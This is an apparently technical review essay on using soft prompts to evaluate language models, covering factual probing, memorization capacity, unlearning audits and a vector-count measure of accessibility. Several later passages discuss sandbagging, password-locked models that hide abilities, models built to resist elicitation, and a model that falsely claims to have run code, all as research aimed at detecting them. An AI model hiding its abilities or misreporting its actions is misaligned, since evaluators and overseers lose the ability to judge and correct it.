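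Searching for the best prompt can instead overstate accuracy. Suppose 100 templates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on 400 questions. The standard error is 2.5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best template would score about 56% by chance. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the template on training questions and reporting its score on test questions, as the rule for soft prompts already requires.

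Learned prompts had replaced written ones in evaluation before Erkan's study. *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) used soft prompts to measure social bias in models such as OPT, and argued that they remove the human bias introduced by writing prompts by hand. Soft prompts do remove the choice of wording, but people still choose the training examples, labels and settings, and a soft prompt trained on skewed examples can carry that skew into the measurement. The researchers found that the measured biases were generally consistent across tuning datasets, which is some reassurance for the datasets they tried.

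### Where ordinary prompting measures better

Soft prompts are unsuitable for measuring how well a model will perform for its users, who type their questions. Users will encounter the failures when a chatbot loops, misreads an instruction or changes its answer because a question is reworded, and tuning a soft prompt would hide those failures. For this purpose, the low percentiles in Maia Polo and colleagues' method are more useful than the best score under any input.

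Ordinary prompting also works on models whose developers don't release the weights or offer soft-prompt tuning. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) compared 20 open and commercial models by asking them for everything they knew about randomly chosen subjects of Wikipedia articles, then checking their statements against reference texts. Precision, the share of a model's statements that the texts supported, reached 82.7%, but no model stated more than 35% of the facts in the texts. The commercial models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored best overall, and an outside evaluator could not have included them in a comparison that required gradients.

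Their benchmark has no training split of correct answers, and it is hard to see what one would contain. The aim is to find out which facts a model states when it isn't asked for a particular one, and training on sample answers would influence that choice. Even requiring models to fit their statements to a standard schema influenced it, raising precision and lowering coverage. The researchers also asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as a "U-Bahn Dresden", about which a model should state nothing. A soft prompt trained to always give an answer in a fixed form could make a model more likely to invent facts about them.

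The methods differ most in the data and access they require:

| Method | Data used | Access needed | Dependence on instruction-following | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Test questions only | Text output | High | The model misreads the task or format |
| Few-shot prompting | A few solved examples (three in Erkan's baseline) | Text output | Moderate, since the model can copy a pattern | Choice, order and layout of the examples |
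| Log-likelihood with listed options | Test questions and their options | Token probabilities | Moderate | The model fails to connect answers with labels |
| Log-likelihood of statements | Questions rewritten as statements | Token probabilities | Low | Familiar wording outranks the truth |
| Answer extraction | Test responses, plus samples for writing the rules | Text output | Moderate | The program picks the wrong answer, or the model never wrote the right one |
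| Many written prompts | Test questions, plus training questions for a search | Text output | High if every prompt relies on instructions | An unrepresentative set of prompts, or selection on the test questions |
| Soft prompt | About 640 labeled examples in Erkan's protocol | Weights, or a service that trains soft prompts | Low | Training fails to find a good input, or adds knowledge |

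## Whether a soft prompt recalls knowledge or supplies it

A soft prompt that raises a model's accuracy may have brought out facts the model had already stored. It may also have learned something from the training questions that helps with the test questions. Researchers ran into this problem in 2021, when they began tuning prompts to find out how many facts a language model knows.

### Tuning prompts to retrieve facts

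In factual probing, a fact is a pair (x, y) that stands in some relation r, such as Mary Cassatt and 1926 for date of death. A prompt for the relation is a phrase with a blank for each, and the model has to fill in y. Qin and Eisner give the example "x performed until his death in y", which suits the singer Cab Calloway but not Cassatt, a woman and a painter. They replaced the words with vectors, so that gradient descent could weaken the parts that didn't fit every case. For each relation they tuned a whole set of these prompts together and combined the predictions:

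p(y | x, r) = Σₜ p(t | r) p(y | t, x),

where p(t | r) is the weight of prompt t, which training also adjusts. They trained on some pairs and tested on others.

Qin and Eisner's main test used BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, and 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The smaller version of BERT got 31.1% of the facts right with hand-written prompts and 34.1% with wordings from Jiang's automatic search. Tuning the input vectors raised accuracy to 48.8%, and tuning vectors in every layer raised it to 50.7%. Almost all of the gain came from tuning the vectors. In the larger BERT, adjusting only the weights of the prompts raised accuracy from 39.4% to 40.0%, while adjusting only the vectors raised it to 50.7%. Qin and Eisner concluded that earlier work had underestimated the knowledge in language models.

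Some of their other results fit that conclusion less well. On Google-RE, a dataset with three relations, the best tuned prompts raised the larger BERT's accuracy from 10.6% to just 12.9%. They also noticed that a relation can have as few as six distinct answers, so the same answers appear in both training and testing. In an appendix, they split the Wikidata facts so that no answer appeared in more than one part. The gain from tuning then fell from about 15 points to 4.1 in the smaller BERT, and from about 12 to 3.2 in the larger one.

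One would expect this if the prompts had partly learned which answers are common. But the stricter division probably overcorrects. A prompt that has learned to favor "French" is at a disadvantage if "French" is never the answer in the test, so the remaining gain may understate how much knowledge the prompts elicited.

### Learning from the training facts

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied the problem with OptiPrompt, their method for tuning a handful of input vectors placed around the subject and the blank. They tested it on 34,039 facts from 41 Wikidata relations in LAMA, a benchmark of factual relations. For each relation, they used 1,000 other facts, 800 for training and 200 for development. OptiPrompt scored 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses gradients to search for prompts made of real tokens.

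The extra 6.4% of facts may not all be facts that BERT already knew, because Zhong and colleagues found that two simple programs could answer many of the questions from the training facts alone, with no language model. This was possible even though learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. One program always gives the most common training answer for the relation, and it scored 17.3%. The other, a naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name, and it scored 24.6%. It did especially well on the "member of" relation (59.6%), where anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and on manufacturers (62.0%), since BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

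A soft prompt might not be flexible enough to use such patterns. To find out, they tuned OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT with random weights. Such a model has learned no facts, so any correct answers must come from the tuning. It scored 19.9% on a slightly reduced version of the test, on which the pretrained model scored 50.8%. The results for single relations are more informative than the average:

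| Relation | Hand-written prompt, pretrained BERT | OptiPrompt, pretrained BERT | OptiPrompt, untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.6% | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| Genre | 0.8% | 63.6% | 55.3% |
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% |
| Instance of | 36.7% | 64.9% | 8.8% |
| Manufacturer | 85.5% | 87.3% | 8.9% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| Capital | 62.1% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Capital of | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.0% |

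Tuning raised accuracy on religion from 0.6% to 76.5%, but much of that rise may not reflect hidden knowledge, because an untrained model gets 53.7% by always giving the same answer. Tuning didn't help on capitals, where there is no common answer to learn, and it lowered accuracy on "capital of" by 17 points. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts bring out this relation well and that training has trouble finding them.

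On "instance of", by contrast, accuracy rose by 28 points, which an untrained model's 8.8% can't easily explain, but some of the rise may come from learning the benchmark's vocabulary. When asked what the Dally M Medal is, BERT answered "prize" with the hand-written prompt and "award", the only answer LAMA accepts, with OptiPrompt. BERT evidently had the relevant knowledge both times, and the tuned prompt supplied the preferred word.

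### Why the untrained score can't simply be subtracted

The 30.9-point difference between 50.8% and 19.9% may understate what the model learned in pretraining, because the pretrained model may also know many of the facts that an untrained one gets by guessing. With the hand-written prompt, for example, BERT already gave 72.2% of people's native languages correctly.

The subtraction can also err in the other direction, because a pretrained model may be better at learning from the training facts. In another control, Zhong and colleagues randomized only the token embeddings and kept the other pretrained layers. The model could no longer recognize any word, yet OptiPrompt scored 45.8% on "member of", compared with 2.2% when all the weights were random. The pretrained layers apparently made it easier for tuning to link words in a subject's name to answers. Pretraining also helped AutoPrompt learn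 from the training facts. It got nothing right with the untrained model, but with pretrained BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time.

The untrained scores are more useful for comparing models. The larger BERT beat the smaller one by 1.9 points when pretrained (52.7% to 50.8%) but scored slightly lower when untrained (19.3% to 19.9%). Its advantage therefore probably doesn't come from a greater capacity to learn from the training facts, and Zhong and colleagues take it as a sign that the larger model stores slightly more knowledge.

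### Guessable and unguessable facts

They divided LAMA into easy and hard facts to see how much of the improvement could come from guessing. A fact counted as easy if at least one of three models fitted to the training facts got it right: the naive Bayes classifier, a BERT fine-tuned from random weights, or a BERT fine-tuned from random embeddings. The rest counted as hard.

| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
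|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang's search | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt beat hand-written prompts by 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. The easy facts make up less than a third of the benchmark but, weighted by number of facts, account for almost two thirds of the improvement. (This share is approximate because the percentages are averages over relations.) OptiPrompt's lead over AutoPrompt shrinks much less, from 7.4 points on the easy facts to 6.3 on the hard ones. So BERT probably knew more than hand-written prompts had shown, but the overall gain of 17.5 points overstates how much more.

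The division into easy and hard facts is rough. A fact counts as hard only because three particular programs failed to predict it, and the model surely knows some of the easy facts or can read them off the question, such as that the capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo. Tuning the prompt can also hide knowledge. With the hand-written prompt, BERT correctly answered that the mountain Snowdon is in "Wales", although LAMA's expected answer was "Europe". With OptiPrompt, it answered "Antarctica", the most common answer for that relation.

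Written prompts can pick up the same patterns if they are selected on training data. The hand-written prompt for people's jobs was "x has the position of y". Jiang's search added "a" before the blank, and the share of BERT's answers that were "bishop" rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, while the true share was 27.3%. An evaluator comparing soft prompts with written prompts optimized on equal data therefore has to check both for learned answers.

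### Making a model produce any text

The LAMA prompts mostly learned patterns that many facts share. Some of the clearest evidence on whether a soft prompt can also store individual answers comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. One way to check whether unlearning worked is to train a soft prompt to produce the supposedly deleted text. If the prompt succeeds, the model still seems to contain the information.

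Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that this inference fails. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, which the models they tested could not have seen in pretraining. For each question, they added vectors after the text and optimized them to make the model produce the answer. If 3,000 steps weren't enough, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16.

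A Llama 2 model that had never seen the invented authors needed 3.07 vectors per answer on average. A copy trained on the authors needed 2.95, and copies treated with seven unlearning methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. The numbers varied so much between questions that a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but this hardly matters because, with up to 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough to produce every answer, even in the model that had never seen the authors.

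Chen and colleagues then tried strings of random characters, which no model could have learned or predicted. One vector could make a model produce 150 characters, and ten could make it produce more than 400. Each character was one of 94 possibilities and so carries log₂ 94 ≈ 6.55 bits, which means the strings contain about 980 and 2,600 bits. The researchers sometimes had to restart training with a new random seed, and they stopped at 400 characters for lack of computing time, so longer strings may be possible.

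*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes a principle of "minimal information injection", under which an evaluation should not put new information into the model it tests. Without any limit on the input, every model would count as having latent knowledge of every short string, because some input could make it produce that string.

### How much a vector can hold

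Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured capacity more systematically. They trained a vector for each text until a frozen model could reproduce the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

A model can predict much of a book by itself, so the number of tokens overstates what the vector stores. Kuratov and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the information gain

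C = H(text) − H(text | vector),

where H is the model's total cross-entropy over the text in bits, without and with the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B the gain averaged 4,866 bits for book passages and 4,541 bits for random words. The vector therefore supplied about the same amount of information in both cases, and the model's knowledge of English made up the difference in length. The books may have been in the pretraining data, but this didn't seem to help, since fan fiction published after the models' release gave a similar 4,769 bits.

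But their accuracy measure is lenient. It checks each token with all the earlier tokens given correctly, and it tolerates 1% errors. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that 1,568-token texts with 99.96% accuracy on this measure were only 40% correct on average when the model had to continue from its own output. One wrong token near the start can make everything after it wrong. They then lengthened the text one token at a time until the model failed to reproduce it exactly. One vector in Llama-3.1-8B still held 1,438 tokens on average, so the large capacity does not depend on the lenient measure.

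Capacity grows with the number of vectors. A smaller Llama model's capacity rose from 512 tokens with one vector to 7,168 with sixteen, or 14 times as many. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the information a transformer can memorize from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, which fits these measurements.

Memorizing a benchmark's answers takes little of a soft prompt's capacity. The ten-vector soft prompt described earlier has a raw capacity of 655,360 bits, 512 times the 1,280 bits needed to store the correct letters for 640 four-option questions. A model can use only part of that capacity. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector has 65,536 bits but supplied fewer than 5,000, or about 7%. If ten vectors hold roughly ten times as much as one, they can supply about 45,000 bits, still 35 times what the letters need. Even one vector could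 supply enough. A soft prompt's small size, 0.0006% of a model's parameters, is therefore no evidence that it can't memorize its training answers.

Besides having enough capacity, a soft prompt that stored 640 labels would have to make the model give each label in response to the right question. This is harder than storing a text, which only requires triggering one fixed sequence of tokens. In the lookup-table experiments described earlier, a vector in every layer could hold only about 200 arbitrary associations. Erkan also uses only 80 training steps for about 640 questions, each seen once, while Chen and colleagues allowed thousands of steps for a single answer.

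Tarasov and colleagues also found that storing a text in this way impairs the model. With a crammed vector in the input, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, even when the input also included the original passage, and the model lost almost all ability to generate answers as text. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored performance. A soft prompt that stored its training answers by the same mechanism would probably do badly on new questions, so good held-out performance is some evidence against that kind of memorization. It is weaker evidence against milder kinds that leave the model's other abilities intact.

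### What a held-out test blocks

Each of Chen and colleagues' soft prompts learned the very text that it then had to produce. An evaluator who tests on different questions blocks this, and the reason can be made precise. Let T be the training answers, V the test answers, M the frozen model and S the soft prompt, and treat the questions as given. Training computes S from T, M and some random numbers, so S can only contain information about V that was already in T or M. In the notation of information theory,

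I(S; V | M) ≤ I(T; V | M),

where I(S; V | M) is the number of bits that S reveals about V to someone who already has M. If the training answers reveal nothing about the test answers beyond what the model contains, the right-hand side is zero. The soft prompt then can't supply any test answers, however many vectors it has and however long it trains.

In practice the right-hand side is rarely zero, because benchmark designers usually take the training and test questions from the same source. The simplest leak is answer frequency. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%. If C is correct 40% of the time and the soft prompt teaches the model to choose C whenever it doesn't know, the score rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%. (This assumes that C is equally common among the questions the model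 knows.) None of this 10.5-point gain comes from recall. Putting the options in a random order for each question removes this leak, but that fix isn't available for a yes/no test with mostly "yes" answers.

Subtler regularities, such as the link between a person's name and native language, also get through, as do duplicates. For example, a training question that asks for Germany's capital gives away the answer to a test question that asks which country has Berlin as its capital. Zhong and colleagues' training set shared no subject–object pairs with LAMA, but overlap is harder to detect in a free-text benchmark because a search for identical wording will miss paraphrases.

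We can learn little about arithmetic from the inequality. A word problem contains all the facts needed to solve it, but a model may still lack the method. All the solved examples share that method, so no way of splitting the problems can keep it out of the training set. For GSM8K, training on different kinds of target answers, as proposed earlier, is a better test.

### Controls for a claim about knowledge

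The knowledge curves in Erkan's experiments are flat, so there is little gain to explain. But anyone who claims that a soft prompt reveals knowledge that other prompts miss needs to show that the tuning didn't supply it. The LAMA and unlearning studies suggest four controls. Each removes either the model's knowledge or the useful content of the training data, and keeps the rest of the procedure the same.

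**An untrained model.** The evaluator tunes a soft prompt on a model with the same architecture as the tested model but random weights. Any score above chance must come from patterns in the prompt's training data. A random model can't be expected to write readable answers, so the evaluator would have to rank the options by log-likelihood. A low score is weak evidence that the data can't teach the answers, because random networks are hard to tune with so few vectors. Fine-tuning the untrained model gives a better idea of what the data could teach. On LAMA's manufacturer relation, the untrained BERT scored 8.9% with OptiPrompt and 70.2% with fine-tuning.

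**A model known to lack the facts.** This control avoids the weakness of a random network, since the model is competent in general and lacks only the relevant facts. Those facts can be invented or more recent than the pretraining data. The best version uses two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included the facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) judges unlearning against models retrained without a set of invented facts, across 45 combinations of model and random seed.

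The evaluator would tune a soft prompt for each copy on some of the invented facts and test it on the others. Suppose tuning raises the score from 30% to 70% in the copy trained on the facts, and from 5% to 20% in the other. Then 15 points of the 40-point gain could come from format and guessing, which leaves about 25 points for recall. This estimate assumes guessing helps both copies equally, but it may help the first copy less because it has fewer questions left to guess.

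**Shuffled labels.** The evaluator marks a random option as correct in each training question and then tunes as usual. The prompt can still learn the format, but the marked answers are unrelated to the questions. The share of these random labels that the model reproduces on the training questions measures how much the prompt has memorized. With 640 four-option questions, chance gives about 160 matches with a standard error of 11, so 200 matches would be a clear sign of memorization. This would directly test whether 80 steps are too few to store answers, but no published study of soft prompts appears to report it.

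The other measurement is accuracy on the real test questions. If prompts trained on random labels do as well as prompts trained on correct ones, the correct labels can't have contributed much. If they do worse, the result is ambiguous, because random labels may have taught the model to disregard the question. The evaluator can preserve the overall answer frequencies by shuffling the correct letters among the questions instead of drawing new ones. But shuffling destroys the links between particular words and answers that Zhong and colleagues wanted to detect, so they kept the labels and randomized the model's embeddings instead.

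**Facts with no shared pattern.** *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) trains on one part of a set of independent facts and tests on the rest. It also states the condition for a valid test, that training on one part must not improve accuracy on the other in a model that has learned neither. Randomly drawn birthdays of invented people would meet this condition. Training on 640 of them could teach a model to answer with a date in the right format, but nothing about anyone else's birthday, and a guess would be right about once in 365 tries. If a model had already learned all the birthdays, and a soft prompt trained on some of them raised its accuracy on the others from 20% to 60%, nearly all of the improvement would have to come from recall or better formatting. Log-likelihood scoring could separate the two by showing whether the right date was already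 the most probable one without the soft prompt.

Such facts are artificial, so a good result would show that ten vectors and 80 steps can bring out stored facts without teaching new ones, but not that they did so on a trivia benchmark where many answers can be guessed. For a real benchmark, the evaluator would still have to divide the questions as Zhong and colleagues did, and report the gain on the questions that programs fitted to the training data couldn't answer correctly.

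## The number of vectors as a measure of accessibility

Erkan's protocol gives every model ten vectors and compares the resulting scores. An evaluator can instead fix the score and count how many vectors a model needs to reach it. Nordby proposed this count as a measure of how accessible a behavior is. If one vector is enough, the model produces the behavior readily. If it takes hundreds, the evaluator has to specify a great deal to elicit the behavior. If no number is enough, no input may be able to elicit it. The idea builds on Lester and colleagues' observation that larger models tended to need fewer vectors.

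For a model M, a set of examples D and a loss threshold T, Nordby defines the conditional distance as

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T,

where L(M, D, n) is the model's loss with a trained soft prompt of n vectors. Many tasks have no obvious threshold, so he mostly uses conditional saturation, the point at which another vector hardly helps:

Sat(M, D) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε,

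where ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. (The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, so that any improvement at all would satisfy the formula, but the text around it makes the intention clear.)

### Results for small models

Nordby first posted the study in February 2024. He ran it on a single graphics card, which limited him to small models. Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of open base models, in versions with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. These are the losses for the 410-million-parameter version, on data held out from training:

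| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict text from the Pile | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat a one-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a five-token string | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
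| Find a path across a board | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |

Pythia was pretrained on the Pile, so Nordby included the Pile as a task for which the model was already optimized and soft prompts shouldn't help. A clear improvement could have meant that the model was sandbagging, or performing worse than it could. He found no clear improvement. The loss was slightly higher with 64 vectors than without any, which he suggests was due to noisy or unfinished training. Training that can't quite match the loss of 2.64 reached without vectors would probably also miss a hidden improvement of a few hundredths.

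In the repetition task, the model had to write a fixed string over and over. Nordby concludes from the one-token result that even small models have easily accessible machinery for repetition. Longer strings, such as "the great and terrible meowster jones", needed more vectors partly because the vectors had to store more. In his sample output, the string doesn't appear in the text before the soft prompt, so the vectors had to supply the words as well as trigger the repetition.

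The number of vectors needs to be reported with the performance they achieve. When predicting the token eight places ahead, the model has a loss of 7.10, which means it gives the right token a typical probability of about 0.0008. Because the loss barely falls after the first vector, the task would look easy to elicit if judged by saturation alone. Nordby suggests that the soft prompt may simply push the model toward common tokens.

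Nordby also tried to undo post-training in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with a base version and a chat version. On general web text, the base version had a loss of 2.3097 and the chat version 2.3342. He trained soft prompts for both on this kind of text. With 64 vectors, the losses fell to 2.2848 and 2.2935, which reduced the gap by almost two thirds. Four vectors were enough to bring the chat version's loss below that of the untuned base version, though some of that gain came from adapting to the web text, since the base version improved too.

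The chat version was still much more likely than the base version to write dialogue. Nordby explains that the training text contained too little dialogue to suppress this. The chat version was also more willing than before to take part in questionable behavior while playing the assistant. Its average loss on web text can therefore come close to the base version's even though the two models still behave differently in conversation.

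### Soft prompts computed from stated conditions

For pathfinding and chess, Nordby wanted to control how the model performed a task as well as whether it did. He therefore trained small neural networks that compute the soft prompt from a list of conditions c. Each vector has its own network,

s = W₂ f(W₁c + b₁) + b₂,

where f is a fixed nonlinear function applied to 128 intermediate values, and training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The language model stays frozen. In chess, the conditions are the two players' ratings, so an evaluator can train on games of every standard and then ask for moves at a chosen level. This replaces the reward signal that reinforcement learning would use.

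In the pathfinding task, the model reads an eight-by-eight board with obstacles and writes the moves from A to B, or says that no path exists. The conditions specify how many moves should be wasted and how many should be illegal. When asked for two of each, the 410-million-parameter model with 64 vectors gave a perfect answer on one board but wrongly declared another unsolvable. The smallest model with one vector learned the format, but its moves had little to do with the board. Its loss had still fallen from 4.00 to 1.15, so most of the improvement in loss came before the model showed much sign of pathfinding.

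In chess, the loss kept falling up to much larger numbers of vectors. The smallest model's loss fell from 2.99 with no vectors to 1.31 with 16 and 0.994 with 512, then stopped improving. The 160-million-parameter model was still improving slightly at 1,024 vectors, with a loss of 0.910, but it struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby infers that the models have no significant chess ability, only components that the vectors can repurpose to imitate surface features such as the notation. He adds that the test might also have missed an ability tied to a different notation.

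The soft prompts may have taught the models some of this. Nordby trained them on about 28 million tokens of chess, whereas Erkan uses about 640 examples. The networks that produce the vectors also contain far more trained numbers than the vectors themselves. For the smallest model, each vector has 512 numbers, but the network that produces it has 66,432. With 1,024 vectors, the networks have about 68 million trained numbers in total, nearly as many as the frozen model has. They can't use all of this freedom, because their only inputs are two ratings, but the number of vectors in this experiment still isn't comparable with the number in the repetition task.

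### Reading a distance from the losses

For the nine-token string, the loss is 1.82 with four vectors and 0.557 with 16. If loss falls steadily as vectors are added, the conditional distance at a threshold of T = 1 is between 5 and 16. The range can't be narrowed further because Nordby tested only a few lengths. With T = 2, the distance would be between 2 and 4, and with T = 0.1, between 17 and 64.

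At the same threshold of 1, the five-token string has a distance of 17 to 64, farther than the nine-token string. "meowster jones" seems unlikely to be less accessible to a model than a longer phrase that ends in the same two words. Nordby attributes the result to unstable training and thinks better settings and more computing power would probably have removed it.

Saturation is even more sensitive to the chosen cutoff. For the smallest model on chess, going from 4 to 16 vectors reduces the loss by an average of 0.02 per vector, and going from 16 to 64 reduces it by 0.004 per vector. With ε = 0.01, saturation therefore comes at around 16 vectors, yet going from 16 to 512 lowers the loss by a further 0.32 through many small gains. Nordby places saturation at about 512 vectors, which would require an ε below 0.0001. Evaluators who compare models by saturation should therefore fix ε beforehand,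 and preferably define it per doubling of the soft prompt's length rather than per extra vector.

### Why counts are hard to compare

A successful soft prompt of n vectors proves that the conditional distance is at most n, but a failed one doesn't prove that the distance is greater, because the prompt may have been badly trained. Measured distances are therefore upper bounds. If model A reaches the threshold with 4 vectors and model B with 16, B may be farther from the behavior, or its soft prompts may have been trained less well.

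Nordby's results show clear signs of the training problem. He used the same learning rate throughout, and training on most tasks stopped before it had converged. In pathfinding, the loss rose from 0.544 with 16 vectors to 0.588 with 64, although a longer soft prompt should be able to do almost anything a shorter one can. He doubts that overfitting caused this, since the larger models' losses were still falling when training stopped. He also reports only one loss for each setting, with no measure of how much it would vary between runs.

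A longer soft prompt also did worse in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, which tested lengths from 5 to 200 vectors on four classification tasks. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 75.95% with 5 vectors to 83.65% with 100, then fell to 79.92% with 200. These soft prompts had been moved from one model to another, so part of the drop may come from the transfer. An evaluator looking for the smallest sufficient number of vectors can't assume that every larger number will also be enough.

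Vector counts are also hard to compare across models, because a vector holds more numbers in a wider model. Within a single model, counting vectors makes some sense, because capacity grows roughly in proportion to their number, as in the text-storing experiments described earlier. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, when they trained one to five vectors to make a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model write a given text exactly.

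Between models, the exchange rate changes. Meyer and colleagues proved that the number of different texts a model can write from m vectors is at most

(1 + 2r/δ)^(dm),

where d is the width, r limits the size of the vectors and δ is the smallest difference the model can register. The bound on text length is therefore proportional to d × m, not to m alone. It exceeded the measured growth by a factor of about 8 in one Pythia model and 20 in the Qwen model, so multiplying by the width wouldn't make the counts equivalent either.

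### Counting parameters or bits instead

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures accessibility in a smaller unit, the number of a model's own parameters that have to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A single soft-prompt vector of width 4,096 has 4,096 trainable parameters, which is already in the latter range. Changing the input may be less effective than changing the weights, but if the two are at all similar, many abilities would have a conditional distance of one or two vectors, and the number of vectors couldn't rank them.

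Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use bits, which mean the same thing at every width. Their measure adds up the loss on each of n training examples just before the model trains on it, then subtracts what n new examples would cost after training:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × (final test loss).

Suppose four training examples take 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 bits to encode, and the final test loss is 0.3 bits per example. The excess description length is 4.0 − (4 × 0.3) = 2.8 bits. This is the amount of information from the training examples that was useful on new ones. If the labels are random, its expected value is zero however many of them the model memorizes, whereas a count of vectors has no such safeguard against memorization.

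Format still counts toward the total, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens, which would be just "Berlin" in "#### Berlin". *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several model families and reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. However, the measure doesn't solve the training problem, because two training procedures can give different values for the same model and data, as Donoway and colleagues show.

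Comparison with a control helps with both problems. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares how readily a model learns different behaviors when only some of its LoRA parameters are trained. One behavior was claiming to have run code that it hadn't run, which an earlier search had found in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The two controls were lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, and the search had found no prompts that elicited either. With 5% of the LoRA parameters trained, the false claims reached 64% of their level with all the LoRA parameters trained, while both controls reached 0%.

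The difference disappeared when Kane and colleagues trained all the parameters, and when they trained too few, the model learned nothing. They haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behavior, but the same design would suit soft prompts. If a behavior needs 2 vectors and several controls of similar difficulty need 50 in the same model, neither the model's width nor a generally poor learning rate can easily explain the gap.

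### Hidden abilities and gradient access

Nordby wanted a measure that would still work if a model tried to hide what it could do. He argues that a differentiable model, one through which gradients can pass, "cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts". This is a stronger claim than the earlier point that the kind of optimizer that produced a model should be good at finding inputs for it. A model might deceive a person who reads its answers, but the optimizer works directly with the computation that produces them.

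Good evidence supports a weaker claim, that training finds abilities which prompting misses. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless the input contained a password. Prompting brought out the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning worked for their new type of password-locked model. They therefore recommend fine-tuning whenever possible. Kane and colleagues tried ten prompting attacks on five models with planted behaviors. None of the attacks distinguished these models from controls, but limited fine-tuning did so for all five.

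Both studies changed weights, though, while a soft prompt can change only the input. The stronger claim also wrongly assumes that having a gradient guarantees reaching a solution. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the current soft prompt, not whether a very different one would work or how to find it. Pretraining shows that gradient descent can find good weights for predicting text, but not that it can find an input for some other task with those weights fixed. Nordby's own training had trouble with a five-token string, even though no model was hiding it. He acknowledges that results depend on the settings and the path training takes, and that a model able to resist gradient descent during its own training might also resist soft prompts, though he doubts that current architectures allow this.

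Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that developers can build models that withhold knowledge and resist several kinds of elicitation, although they did not test soft prompts.

Password-locked models can be used to measure how often soft-prompt training fails. If a five-token password unlocks an ability, five vectors equal to the embeddings of those tokens must also unlock it, provided they occupy the same place in the input. If T is set to the loss the model achieves with the password, the conditional distance is therefore at most five. An evaluator could train five vectors on examples of the task, without using the password, and check whether they reach T. If they didn't, the training would be at fault, because five vectors that reach T are known to exist. Repeating this with many locked models would give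 a false-negative rate for a particular set of training settings, at least for abilities hidden in this way.

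## Why one soft-prompt procedure suits some architectures better than others

The false-negative rate of soft-prompt training may differ between kinds of model. If training misses 2% of the available answers in a large transformer and 15% in a small one, the small model will look less knowledgeable than it is. Erkan and co-authors nevertheless describe soft-prompt evaluation as "efficient, fair, and architecture-agnostic".

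"Architecture-agnostic" may only mean that the procedure can run on any model that takes embeddings and lets gradients pass back to them. In that sense, the term is largely accurate. In *MambaPEFT*, Yoshimura, Hayashi and Maeda (2024) applied soft prompts unchanged to Mamba, a language model without attention, but they had to redesign prefix tuning because Mamba has no keys or values to hold the trained vectors.

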